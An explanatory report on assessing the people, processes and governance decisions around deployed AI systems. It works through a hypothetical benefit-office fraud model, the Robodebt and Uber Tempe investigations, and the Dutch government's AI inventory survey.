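# Assessing the people, processes and governance decisions behind deployed AI systems

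## What an organisational assessment of AI covers

An organisational assessment of AI is a structured examination of the people, processes and decisions around an AI system. It covers who bought the system and why, who checks its output, what the organisation knew at launch, and how it responded to complaints. The assessor has to read minutes and complaint files, interview staff and watch the work being done, whereas an engineer can test a model without meeting anyone who uses it. Technical testing remains necessary, but a system can pass its tests and still do harm because of how an organisation uses it.

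A hypothetical housing-benefit office handles 40,000 claims a year and has bought a fraud-risk model from a software supplier. The model flags 2,000 of those claims as possible fraud, which is 5%, or about 40 a week. A caseworker looks at each flagged claim and decides whether to stop payment.

### Model, system and organisation

The model is the trained or fitted component that turns inputs into predictions, text or other outputs. At the invented office, it takes the details of a claim and returns a risk score. The AI system is the model together with the software, data and settings through which people use it. Here that means the link to the claims database, the screen the caseworker reads, and the threshold above which a score becomes a flag. If a manager lowers the threshold, the caseworkers get more flags from the same model. The organisation around the system includes its staff, managers,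 budget, complaints desk and contract with the supplier.

The boundary an assessor draws determines what the assessment can find. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews AI audits that look beyond the single model and identifies six elements they may cover: input data, the model, its output, the user's interaction with it, the deployment, and the wider ecosystem. An audit of the benefit office that stopped at the output would check the flags but not how caseworkers use them.

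This report refers throughout to two kinds of organisation, providers and deployers. Under the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*), a provider is a person or body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, whether for payment or free of charge. A deployer is a person or body that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional use. In the invented case, the supplier is the provider and the benefit office is the deployer. One organisation can be both, as when a hospital builds an alert for its own wards. Providers and deployers have different legal duties. They also have different information, since the supplier knows how it trained the model and the office knows what happened to the claimants.

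### People, processes and governance decisions

An assessment of people looks at competence, workload and authority. Suppose a caseworker sees that a flag is based on an out-of-date address. She can stop the payment, but to clear the flag she needs the signature of a manager who is away until Thursday. She may be competent and still lack the authority to correct the error. Human oversight means people monitoring a system's outputs with the ability and authority to correct or stop them, so her lack of authority is a weakness in oversight even though a human looks at every case.

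The targets of an AI audit in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) include how users understand, trust and respond to a model's recommendations, and whether they rely on them too readily. An assessor can check for over-reliance with a seeded test, which involves placing known errors among real cases and measuring the share that the reviewers catch.

Processes are the organisation's routines for testing, monitoring, handling complaints and controlling changes. If the supplier sends the benefit office an updated model, change control requires somebody to test the new version before it is used on live claims. That test is a control, meaning a step meant to prevent or catch a failure. A written procedure shows that the control exists on paper. To judge its operating effectiveness (whether it works in practice over a period), an assessor would check the records of the last few updates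 to see who tested what and when.

A certificate for an organisation's processes can be mistaken for one that also covers its people. ISO/IEC 42001 is a standard for managing AI, published jointly by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) points out that an audit against this standard establishes whether management processes exist, but does not address what staff understand. The benefit office could therefore be certified even if its caseworkers did not know what a flag meant. Other industries, such as nuclear power, have rules for certifying what individual operators know.

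A governance decision is a choice to buy, launch, change, restrict, continue or stop a system, made by someone with the authority to do so. At the invented office, the director renews the supplier's contract at the end of the first year. An assessor would ask what the director had read about complaints by then, whether anyone had proposed a pause, and who could have refused to sign. The answers depend partly on safety culture, the shared habits and expectations that shape how an organisation treats risk and bad news. If team leaders have learned that raising problems is unwelcome, the director may have renewed the contract in good faith without knowing about the complaints.

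A single wrongly stopped payment can involve people, processes and governance decisions. A tired caseworker may accept the system's flag, the complaints desk may log the claimant's letter as a general enquiry, and management may keep the system running because no complaints appear in its figures. An assessor who reports only the caseworker's mistake leaves out the more useful findings.

### Evaluation, audit, certification, inspection and investigation

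Organisational assessment overlaps with several established activities, and writers on AI use their names loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as measuring or analysing the properties of a model, system or organisation. It uses assessment as the general word for either or both. A model evaluation is a narrower, technical exercise in which developers or outside testers run the model on prepared data to measure how often it is right, or to test whether it can do something dangerous.

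ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) define an audit as a systematic, independent and documented process for obtaining evidence and judging objectively how far the evidence meets a set of criteria. Those criteria can come from law, a contract, an industry standard or the organisation's own policies. The guidelines also sort audits by who carries them out. The benefit office's own audit team would perform a first-party audit. The office would perform a second-party audit if it examined its supplier, as a customer with an interest in the result. An independent certification body or a government regulator performs a third-party audit.

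Certification goes further than an audit because it ends in a certificate. ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes it as written assurance from an independent body that a product, process, service or system meets specific requirements. ISO writes standards but doesn't issue certificates. An audit can supply the evidence for a certificate, but Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing large language models*, warn against equating auditing with certification, which also needs a predefined standard and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. Inspection is more limited. ISO's example is the regular check on a fire extinguisher, and the nearest equivalent at the benefit office would be a monthly check that the live threshold still matches the one management agreed.

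Accident investigation starts from harm and works backwards to its causes. Two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. According to Davis and colleagues, later analyses found that an update to the control software had gone into service without adequate review, and that the pilots lacked training in countering the errors that followed. The investigators reached these findings about process and people by asking what had caused the crashes, rather than by working through a checklist of requirements.

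| Activity | Who does it | When | Against what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | The developer or outside testers | Mostly before release, and again after changes | Benchmarks or performance targets |
| Audit | Internal auditors, a customer or an independent body | At planned intervals or on request | Stated requirements in law, contracts, policies or standards |
| Certification | An independent certification body | Before it issues or renews a certificate | A published standard or scheme |
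| Inspection | An inspector or a trained member of staff | Regularly, while the product is in use | Specified criteria for that product |
| Accident investigation | An investigation body, a regulator or the organisation itself | After harm or a near miss | No fixed list, since the aim is to establish causes |

An organisational assessment can be an audit when there are clear requirements to hold the organisation to, or it can be more open-ended. Mökander and colleagues separate compliance audits, which compare an organisation or system with set rules, from risk audits, which examine how something works and what could go wrong. Strictly speaking, the open-ended kind is an assessment and not an audit, so a reader who sees the word "audit" on a report should check which kind the assessor carried out. The two kinds offer different assurance, meaning the justified confidence that an assessment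 gives to the people who rely on it. A clean compliance audit of the invented office gives assurance that it met the listed requirements, but none about caseworkers' workload unless the requirements covered it.

### The governance, model and application layers

Much of the current discussion divides AI audits into three layers. Mökander and colleagues proposed this division in 2023 for large language models, the general text models behind chatbots. Earlier AI audits mostly checked one application against the rules of one sector, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. That approach was hard to apply to language models, which developers release without a fixed purpose and other people build into thousands of products.

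The governance, model and application layers of an AI assessment broadly derive from three older traditions. The governance layer draws on information technology auditing, which examines a company's development processes and quality management. The model layer uses methods from computer science for testing and verifying models. The application layer draws on product certification, which checks that consumer goods are safe and legal before they go on sale.

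In this scheme, a governance audit examines whether the provider's management structures are adequate, documents how the model was developed, and maps who is responsible for what. This requires extensive access to premises, staff and documents. A model audit examines properties such as performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness after initial training, before anyone adapts the model to a particular use. An application audit examines a finished product. It checks that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the provider intended, then tracks its effects on people, including after launch. Outsiders can often do much of this with access to little more than the product's inputs and outputs.

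Each layer produces information that the others use. The application auditor relies on the weaknesses recorded in a model audit to decide where to look, and the provider revises the model based on logs from real use.

The scheme does not cover the management of an organisation that only uses a language model, such as the benefit office. Its governance layer covers the companies that develop the models, and its application layer covers the product. Mökander and colleagues considered extending governance audits to the downstream developers who build applications, but decided against it because so many scattered organisations would need auditing. That is a good reason not to require an audit of every one, but it does not show that a careful assessment of one benefit office would be difficult. An organisational assessment of a deployer essentially applies the governance layer's questions to the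 organisation using the system.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adapt the layers for a company's own auditors. They keep the model and governance levels and add a system level between them for things such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. They judge that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because new ways of getting round its safeguards keep appearing, and that findings about governance last longest, because lines of authority seldom change. They based this ranking on reasoning about leading AI developers, not on measurements, and it might be reversed in, for example, a benefit office that reorganises its teams every year.

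### The frontier and the systems beyond it

A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable of its time. Brundage and colleagues define "near" as performing no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of capability tests, so the models that qualify change as the state of the art advances. The AI Act similarly defines "high-impact capabilities" as those that match or exceed the capabilities shown by the most advanced general-purpose models.

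The usual focus on frontier AI leaves out two groups of systems. The first is narrower or older models, such as risk scores, hiring tools, medical alerts and driving software. The benefit office's fraud model, which was never near the frontier, is in this group. The second is general models that ordinary organisations build into their work, for example to draft letters or summarise case notes. Such a model may be at the frontier when an organisation adopts it, but the organisation is still not an AI developer. Brundage and colleagues expressly exclude companies that only deploy or integrate other people's systems from their proposal.

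Systems can also become neglected as they age. A leading model drops out of the one-year window about twelve months after a better one overtakes it, but it can stay in use. If the invented office also used that model to draft letters to claimants, the letters would matter just as much to the people who received them, and the model would make the same mistakes as before, but fewer researchers would be looking for those mistakes.

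Depending on another organisation's general model also creates organisational problems. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology firm that lost access to Anthropic's model Claude without warning. The cut-off disrupted more than 60 accounts, and the firm's only recourse was an online form. An assessor might have identified that risk by reviewing Belo's contract and fallback plans, but would not have found it by testing Claude's abilities.

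Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a downstream company would be fully credible only if somebody had also audited the frontier model it builds on. The same limit applies to any deployer that buys a risk score. The benefit office can examine its own caseworkers and decisions thoroughly, but it has to rely on the supplier for some facts about the model, and a good assessment makes clear which ones.

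### How common these assessments are

Organisational assessments of AI are still uncommon. Scientists, AI developers and officials from 13 countries contributed to an international exchange on AI safety research in Singapore in May 2026. Its consensus was that audits of organisational safety are not common in AI, and that some organisations deploying AI lack effective safety measures around their systems. The consensus included no count, and it concerned general-purpose AI, so it is only indirect evidence about narrow tools like the fraud model. Gomez and colleagues reached a similar view of the leading developers. They found plenty of outside testing of particular capabilities, and security certificates, but little evidence of assurance that covered company-wide governance.

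The research literature leans the same way. *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani and colleagues, 2025) catalogued 791 measures that researchers have proposed for responsible AI. About 57% apply to the model, 43% to its output and 25% to how users interact with that output (a measure can count in more than one group). Davis and colleagues narrowed 4,259 documents on AI auditing to 58 that focused on the connections between a system's parts and its surroundings. About two-thirds of the 58 proposed or conceptualised an approach instead of applying an existing one. Twenty of the 58 dealt with healthcare, seven with hiring and only three with public services.

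These figures count publications, and the search that produced the 58 was run in November 2024, so they are a poor guide to what happens inside offices and hospitals. Some organisations probably examine their own staff and decisions without telling anyone. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) observe in *Can AI be Auditable?* that the results of internal audits rarely reach outsiders. If the invented benefit office reviewed its caseworkers' decisions but did not publish the report, the review would not appear in these figures.

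## Why testing the model is not enough

A short argument explains why an assessor may need to look beyond the model:

1. Whether an AI system harms people depends on how an organisation uses it.
2. How an organisation uses it depends on its staff and on the decisions its managers make.
3. Tests of the model do not observe the staff or the decisions.
4. So a good test result cannot establish, on its own, that the organisation's use of the system is safe.

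This conclusion is limited because a bad test result can still be reason enough to reject a system. If the invented benefit office's fraud model flagged claims at random, the office could return it to the supplier without interviewing the caseworkers.

### How well the premises hold

Almost all the harm that could occur at the benefit office depends on how the risk score is used, because a score sitting in a database does not stop anyone's payment. But a thief could steal a model, or the personal data behind it, before anybody had used it. Brundage and colleagues also point out that harm can arise from a model that its developer never puts into an outward-facing system. These exceptions give little reason to rely on testing alone, because a test of the model's accuracy would not reveal weak security at the developer either.

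How a system is used still depends on people, even when it acts without a human in between. If the office's software stopped payments automatically, there would be no caseworker to make mistakes when tired, but somebody would still have decided to remove the caseworker, chosen the threshold and settled what a claimant could do about an error. Automation moves the human influence from daily review to a few earlier decisions. When thousands of customers use a product in the same locked-down way, their organisations make less difference, so a test of the product covers more of the risk.

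A tester who runs a model on prepared data sees only the model. A broader trial could also test how people use it, by sitting twenty caseworkers in front of the real screen and recording what they do with the flags. That would be much better evidence than an accuracy score, but the caseworkers would know they were being watched and would have no backlog. A trial before launch also cannot observe decisions made afterwards, such as a manager's choice to lower the threshold eight months later.

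### One model, two very different results

Suppose that 600 of the invented office's 2,000 flags are right and 1,400 are wrong. A tester would report that the model's precision, the share of its flags that are correct, is 30%. The number of people who wrongly lose payment also depends on how many of the wrong flags the caseworkers clear:

wrongful stops = wrong flags × (1 − share of wrong flags cleared)

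If caseworkers clear 90% of the wrong flags, 140 people wrongly lose payment. If they clear 45%, 770 people do. The model and its test result are the same in both cases. The last row of the table shows how much better the model would have to be for hurried caseworkers to do as little damage as careful ones.

| Invented scenario | Wrong flags | Share cleared | Wrongful stops | Wrongful stops as a share of all stops |
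|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful review | 1,400 | 90% | 140 | 19% |
| Hurried review | 1,400 | 45% | 770 | 56% |
| Hurried review with a better model | 255 | 45% | 140 | 19% |

The final column assumes that caseworkers uphold all 600 correct flags. On these figures, the supplier would have to remove more than four-fifths of the wrong flags to match what careful review achieves with the existing model.

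Testing the model still matters under this formula. Halving the wrong flags halves the wrongful stops at any given clearance rate, and a model that made no mistakes would leave caseworkers nothing to catch. In practice, though, the number of wrong flags probably affects the clearance rate. A caseworker who rarely sees a wrong flag may stop looking for them, and a better model would then reduce wrongful stops by less than the formula predicts. The office can't tell from the model's test results whether this is happening, so it has to measure the clearance rate, for instance with a seeded test.

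### Robodebt

Invented figures can only show that an organisation could make this much difference. Two official investigations, one concerning a benefits agency, offer evidence that organisations do so in practice.

Robodebt was an Australian scheme that began with pilots in 2015 and used automation to recover supposed overpayments of welfare benefits. The software was simple and contained no trained model. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, described it as a set of business rules that could take only defined actions on the data it received (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*). Robodebt is therefore evidence about automated decisions in general, and it applies to AI only by analogy.

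The Tasmanian Times' *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) reprints the commission's account of how the scheme worked. People on benefits reported their earnings to the Department of Human Services every fortnight, while their employers reported earnings to the tax office for longer periods, often a whole year. If the two records disagreed and the person did not explain the difference, the software spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. It then treated the person as overpaid in any fortnight when this average exceeded the permitted income. The law, however, based the benefit on what the person actually earned in each fortnight.

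In an invented example, a woman earns A$26,000 from July to December, loses her job, and claims benefit from January to June. She correctly reports no earnings for those 13 fortnights. Averaging spreads the A$26,000 over all 26 fortnights of the financial year, so the software attributes A$1,000 of earnings to each fortnight she was on benefit. It then calculates a debt she does not owe, even though its division is correct.

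The department had matched tax records before, but its officers picked out about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year, checked each one, and contacted the person and, if necessary, the employer. The new scheme covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. It left people to disprove a debt with payslips that could be five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

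Officials had legal warnings before the scheme started. In late 2014, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, expressed concern that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 included the department's advice that the law would need to change. The proposal to Cabinet the following month did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed.

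The Department of Human Services then learned from its 2015 pilots that only about 40% of people made contact after receiving a letter. The software averaged the income of anyone who didn't respond, which implied that most people would face a debt based on averaged income. The department launched the full online version in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots, and was soon sending 20,000 letters a week. By late January 2017, it had raised debts based on averaged income against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

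Further warnings followed. Members of the appeals tribunal set aside individual debts, ruling that an average could not prove them. The department complied in those cases but kept averaging everyone else's income. In August 2018 a law firm's draft advice concluded that the law did not permit the practice, but nobody finalised the draft or acted on it. The government stopped raising debts from averages alone in November 2019. It later repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

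The technical causes were the averaging rule and several software faults. The system sometimes deleted income that people had already declared, and it could count the same earnings twice when an employer's name did not match. The organisational causes were the failure to follow legal advice, the misleading Cabinet proposal, the rushed launch and the response to the tribunal. Officials also deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters to push people online.

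Whether a test would have caught the error depends on what the tester checked the software against. The averaging would have passed a check against the specification, because the program divided as instructed. Comparing its results with a sample of real payslips would have revealed the error quickly and cheaply, which is a point in favour of testing. But officials were already choosing not to act on written advice that an averaged debt might be wrong, and a test would have given them better proof of the same problem.

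An outside check of the rules also failed. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government bodies, examined the scheme's business rules and reported in April 2017 that they accurately reflected the law. Senior officials had given him an untrue explanation of why the 2014 legal advice no longer applied. To discover that, he would have needed to establish what the departments knew and when, which the rules did not show.

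Only two of the royal commission's 57 recommendations deal directly with automated decision-making. The commission also recommended that proposals to Cabinet include any legal advice on the need for new legislation, that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or document why they have not, and that frontline staff have a proper way to tell managers about problems.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

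The second investigation concerns a far more sophisticated system that had a serious technical fault. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's own data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

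The car was travelling at 44 miles an hour when its radar first detected the woman, 5.6 seconds before impact. The software variously classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of where she had been, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. The design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

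The software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but then did not brake for a full second. Uber's engineers had built in this pause because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The pause gave the system time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over. After it, the software could brake hard only if that would avoid a collision altogether. It was too late for that, so the software sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown, and the car hit the woman at 39 miles an hour.

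The operator's job was to watch the road and intervene. Her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down towards it about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the force of the impact.

Uber had made that kind of lapse more likely and harder to notice. Until the autumn of 2017 each test car carried two people. After a new tablet simplified the second person's task of logging events, Uber cut the crew to one, which allowed it to run more cars. The division had no formal safety plan and no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of road testing. A camera filmed each operator, but managers rarely looked at the recordings unless somebody reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators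 who had broken the rule against using phones. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had ever reviewed footage of the operator involved in the crash.

The unstable classification was a technical fault, while the single operator and the rare checks were organisational problems. Other causes are hard to place in either category. The one-second pause was a feature of the software, but it existed because engineers had decided to rely on the operator in an emergency, which made sense only if someone made sure that operators were watching. Uber had also arranged for Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving.

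A test with a person wheeling a bicycle across the middle of a block would probably have exposed the classification fault. People inside the company already knew about the hazard. Uber's training course used motorised dummies to teach operators to watch for jaywalkers, and operators told investigators that they met jaywalkers routinely. So one part of the division was preparing staff for a situation that the software's design left out. An assessor who interviewed both the trainers and the engineers might have noticed the mismatch without running the software.

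The NTSB expected failures from a system still in development, so it reasoned that the danger depended on the system's backups. By March 2018 the main backup was one operator whom nobody was checking, and no test of the software could have shown whether that operator was looking at the road.

### What investigators look for

Investigators tend to find the causes they look for, and both of these inquiries set out to examine organisations. The NTSB, which does not assign blame, named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight, which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture; the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired; and Arizona's insufficient supervision of testing. A reader who takes only the probable cause will attribute the crash to a distracted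 driver and miss the company's role.

Robodebt offers a sharper comparison because a second body examined some of the same events to answer a different question. The royal commission had referred six people for further investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated whether any of the six had engaged in corrupt conduct as the law defines it, and concluded that two had and four had not (*Operation Myrtleford*, 2026).

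One of the four was the minister who took the proposal to Cabinet. The royal commission had raised the possibility that he knew the proposal was misleading, or had dishonestly avoided asking. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found instead that he had relied on his department's assurances, as ministers normally did, while handling 51 proposals in his portfolio during a few weeks of budget meetings. It agreed with many of the royal commission's criticisms of the administration, but stressed that serious maladministration is not the same as corruption. Depending on which account they accept, an assessor could recommend discipline for dishonesty or a redesign of an overloaded approval process.

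This is also a reason for caution with studies that count the causes of AI incidents. The people who code the incidents work from records that others wrote for another purpose. If they can assign only one cause to each incident, they will record Tempe as "human error" and leave out Uber's decision to remove the second operator. If they work from news reports, they will mostly see what was visible on the day. A count is more trustworthy when it separates the immediate trigger from contributing factors and when two people code each case independently. Robodebt and Tempe show how organisational failures do harm, but they are well documented because they were scandals, so they don't show what share of AI failures such causes explain.

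It helps to ask whether the harm would have happened without the supposed cause. The NTSB did this when it considered what an attentive operator could have done. The National Anti-Corruption Commission also judged that if officials had obtained competent independent legal advice before the Cabinet decision, Robodebt would very likely not have gone ahead without a change in the law. Such judgements can be wrong, but they are easier to check against the evidence than a label like "poor culture".

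### Abstraction errors

Brundage and colleagues define an abstraction error as a wrong conclusion reached by treating a partial or simplified unit of analysis as enough to judge the whole. Their example is an auditor who evaluates one component in isolation and draws conclusions about the risk of the entire system and organisation. They wrote about frontier companies, where they see risk as emerging from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices.

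The general idea also applies to a small deployer, but one of the three components, hardware, matters less to it than to a company that trains its own models on large numbers of specialised chips. The benefit office probably runs the fraud model on the supplier's servers, so its only hardware concerns are whether the service stays available and the claimants' data stays secure. The other two components matter as much to the office as to a frontier developer, because the office has its own threshold, screen and database link, and its own managers deciding what to do about complaints.

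The office could make its own abstraction errors. It might assume that the supplier's accuracy figures, which come from the supplier's test data, also apply to local claims. It might treat a written rule that caseworkers must check every flag as evidence that they do. It might also judge all its teams by the one that volunteered for the pilot. A small deployer is more likely than a frontier company to make the first error, because it may have only the supplier's figures.

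Time can have a similar effect. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks as a system changes, and they recommend that auditors state the conditions under which their findings remain valid. For the benefit office, this could be a simple note that the test result applies to a named version of the model at a named threshold.

Assessing only the people and processes is not enough either. Diligent caseworkers, prompt complaint handling and careful minutes don't show whether the model's scores are any good. At the invented office, even the careful caseworkers let through 140 wrongful stops, all of which began with a wrong flag.

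### Whether scarce assessors belong at frontier companies

Someone could accept everything so far and still object to spending assessors' time on benefit offices. They could argue that the gravest risks grow with capability, because a model that can help carry out a major cyberattack threatens far more people than a fraud score does. Brundage and colleagues report that many experts expect frontier systems to exceed human performance at most tasks within the coming years. They also list the shortage of audit providers among the most urgent problems for frontier auditing. On this view, if few people can do this work, they should do it where a missed fault would do the most harm.

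This is a good argument about the most specialised assessors, but it applies less well to assessors in general, because the two jobs need different skills. Someone assessing the benefit office has to understand benefit law, read complaint files and judge whether 40 flags a week is manageable. Few people with those skills would otherwise be testing whether frontier models can write malicious code. However, frontier and ordinary systems do compete for regulators' budgets and politicians' attention.

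Some harms require a capable model, but a simple system can also hurt many people when a powerful organisation uses it. Robodebt's software did little more than division, yet it led to refunds for about 381,000 people. It affected so many people because a government department with broad reach ran it and could take money from people's benefits and tax refunds.

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor went further in 2024 and argued that safety is not a property of a model, because whether an output does harm usually depends on context the model doesn't have. When a model writes a persuasive email, it has no information about whether the sender is a legitimate business or a scammer, and the dangerous part may be a link the sender adds afterwards. They concluded that the main defences against misuse should lie outside the model.

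That reasoning fits the fraud score well, since the same flag is harmless or ruinous depending on what a caseworker does next, but it is too strong as a universal claim. A model that lacks the knowledge to assist with a dangerous task cannot assist with it in any context, so capability limits some harms, and testers can measure capability. It is more defensible to say that a model's properties affect safety but don't determine it on their own. There is then a good case for sending the few frontier specialists to frontier companies, but none for leaving ordinary deployers unexamined.

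### Sector law and measured outcomes

Another objection is that existing law already governs ordinary systems. Employment law covers hiring tools, medical regulation covers clinical alerts, and benefit offices have to follow benefit law whatever software they use. In some sectors, laws or regulators already call for something close to an organisational assessment. For example, US banking regulators issued guidance in 2011 that banks should manage the risk of error and misuse in the models they relied on, including models they had bought. Where such rules exist and are enforced, a separate AI assessment could duplicate the work.

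Robodebt supports this objection up to a point. Australian law already required officials to use actual fortnightly income, and court cases under that law eventually ended the scheme, but only after about four years. The royal commissioner was dismayed that the bodies meant to act as checks, including the Ombudsman and the appeals tribunal, had done nothing to hinder it. The tribunal had ruled correctly in individual cases, but it did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier for the department to ignore. The law was adequate, but nobody connected the rulings with the scheme and made the department respond.

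The operator's conduct in the Tempe crash was already against the rules, because Arizona law forbade drivers to watch a screen and Uber's own policy forbade phones. There was much less law about Uber's conduct. The NTSB found that Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving tests of automated cars, and that federal safety standards for automated driving systems were lacking. An assessor should therefore start from the sector's existing law and find out which of the organisation's decisions it doesn't cover.

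The last objection is that outcomes matter more than process. Claimants care about whether they lose their money and have little interest in the office's minutes. If the office counted its wrongful stops reliably, it would find the difference between 140 and 770 without anyone interviewing a caseworker. Assessing process can also reward organisations for producing documents. This objection is largely right about the goal, and an assessor who can get good outcome data should use it.

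However, good outcome data is often hard to get. A wrongful stop enters the office's figures only if the claimant challenges it and wins. The royal commission had no doubt that some people had paid Robodebts they did not owe because they could not disprove them. Those payments would have looked like successful recoveries in the department's accounts.

The risk of a rare accident is even harder to judge from results. The operator in Tempe had completed the test route 73 times in autonomous mode, had no reportable crashes on her driving record, and had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. At the usual 95% confidence level, 73 trips without a crash rule out only crash rates above about 4% per trip, and a 4% rate would be unacceptable on a public road. By watching a few hours of the camera footage, a manager could have learned much more about the risk before anyone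 was hurt.

Outcome figures also do not show what to change. An office that finds 770 wrongful stops still has to learn whether its caseworkers lack time, cannot see the relevant facts on screen, or need a manager's signature to clear a flag, and each problem needs a different fix.

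## Deciding which systems to assess and how deeply

An organisation can't assess a system it doesn't know it has, so the work starts with an inventory of the AI systems in use. Even large and technically capable organisations can lack a good one. The Australian National Audit Office found that the Australian Taxation Office had 43 AI models of its own in production in 2024, but too little central oversight to govern its use of AI effectively. For 74% of its models in production, the tax office had not completed the ethics assessments its own rules required.

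### Building the inventory

Purchasing records are a good place to begin. An assessor can go through the contracts, invoices and card payments of the past two or three years and ask each supplier whether its product contains AI. This will miss free tools. It will also miss AI features that a supplier adds to a product the organisation already owns, because a software update doesn't produce a new invoice. To find those features, somebody has to read the release notes and check which ones are switched on.

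Interviews can fill some of the gaps if the assessor asks staff what their software scores, ranks, suggests or writes for them, rather than whether they use AI. A caseworker who says she doesn't use AI may still work from fraud flags all day. Staff also need to know that they won't be punished for mentioning an unapproved chatbot. Sign-in records and network logs can reveal tools that staff didn't mention, but they show only that someone opened a service, so the assessor still has to ask what it was for.

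Existing paperwork can save time. According to the OECD, the Canadian government assembled the first version of its AI register from sources it already had, including impact assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions.

The Australian National Audit Office suggests recording each system's type, purpose, cost, risks, performance and role in decisions in an inventory, along with legal and ethical considerations. A deployer should add the name of the person responsible, the version in use, the number of people affected each year and the date of the last assessment. The invented benefit office's entry for its fraud model might show that it scores 40,000 claims a year and flags 2,000, that a caseworker can stop payment after a flag, and that nobody has assessed it since purchase. The inventory should also include simple automated rules that affect people's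 rights or money, since one limited to machine learning would have left out Robodebt.

### The Dutch survey of 2024

For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Algemene Rekenkamer (Netherlands Court of Audit) asked 70 government organisations to list the AI systems they were using, were testing or had tested in the previous five years. All 70 replied, and they reported 433 systems. Of these, 120 were in use, 167 were ongoing experiments, 141 had ended and five had an unknown status.

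Only 22 of the 433 systems (5%) appeared in the government's public algorithm register, so a citizen who relied on it would have missed most of the government's AI. Not every system has to be registered, and many of the 433 were experiments, so organisations didn't necessarily break a rule by leaving the others out. The Dutch cabinet acknowledged in August 2025 that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to PrivacyWeb's *Kamerbrief met kabinetsreactie op rapportage AI- en algoritmerisico's Nederland* (2025).

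The organisations reported a documented risk assessment for 132 of the 287 systems that were in use or under trial (46%). They had none for 81 and didn't know whether the other 74 had one. Some said it was too early to assess the risks because a pilot first had to establish how the system would work. That is a fair reason to postpone a full assessment, but it doesn't explain why a third of the systems that organisations rated high-risk had no documented assessment. Organisations that had assessed risk had mostly done privacy assessments, which may not cover whether the system's output leads to wrong decisions.

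Organisations rated 30 of the 287 systems high-risk under the EU's AI Act and 155 minimal-risk. They have a reason to prefer the lower rating, since the Act sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and no further obligations for minimal-risk ones. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *AI deployed chiefly to increase efficiency of internal processes* reports that Ewout Irrgang, the audit office's vice-president, called for some form of oversight because the government has to rate its own systems. The survey didn't establish that anyone had deliberately chosen a low rating. Three organisations rated fingerprint-matching systems as minimal, limited and high risk respectively, but they may have been using them for different purposes, and the Act's categories depend on the purpose.

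The organisations reported all these figures themselves, and the auditors did not check them. The figures also exclude military systems and chatbots that officials used on personal accounts, so the true number of systems was probably higher than 433. One organisation worried that AI could arrive unnoticed inside ordinary software from a supplier, and such systems would go unreported.

### Ranking by consequence

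Once the list exists, the assessor can rank the systems by what would happen to people if each one went wrong. The main factors are how severe the harm would be, whether it could be reversed, how many people it would affect, how vulnerable they are, how much of the decision is automated, and how easily people can contest it. Bank regulators use a related idea when they ask how material a model is to the business, and the AI Act's list of high-risk uses groups systems by purpose.

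The hypothetical fraud model ranks high on nearly all of these. When review is hurried, hundreds of people a year wrongly lose payments, and claimants have little savings. The office can repay a stopped benefit, but it can't restore a tenancy that someone lost in the meantime. A caseworker reviews each flag, which formally makes the system less automated, but her review offers little protection if she accepts most flags. A claimant can appeal, but only if she understands the letter and acts in time.

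Ranking systems by the severity of harm multiplied by the number of people affected works for common, moderate harms but badly for rare, serious ones. A system that might wrongly put three people in custody would rank below one that mildly inconveniences thousands. It is safer to give any system that could deprive someone of their home, income, health or liberty more than a self-check, however few people it affects.

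### Ranking by training compute

For general-purpose models, the EU uses a threshold that doesn't depend on how the model is used. Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. Its provider then has extra duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks. Training a fraud model on a few hundred thousand past claims might take about 10^12 operations, ten trillion times fewer.

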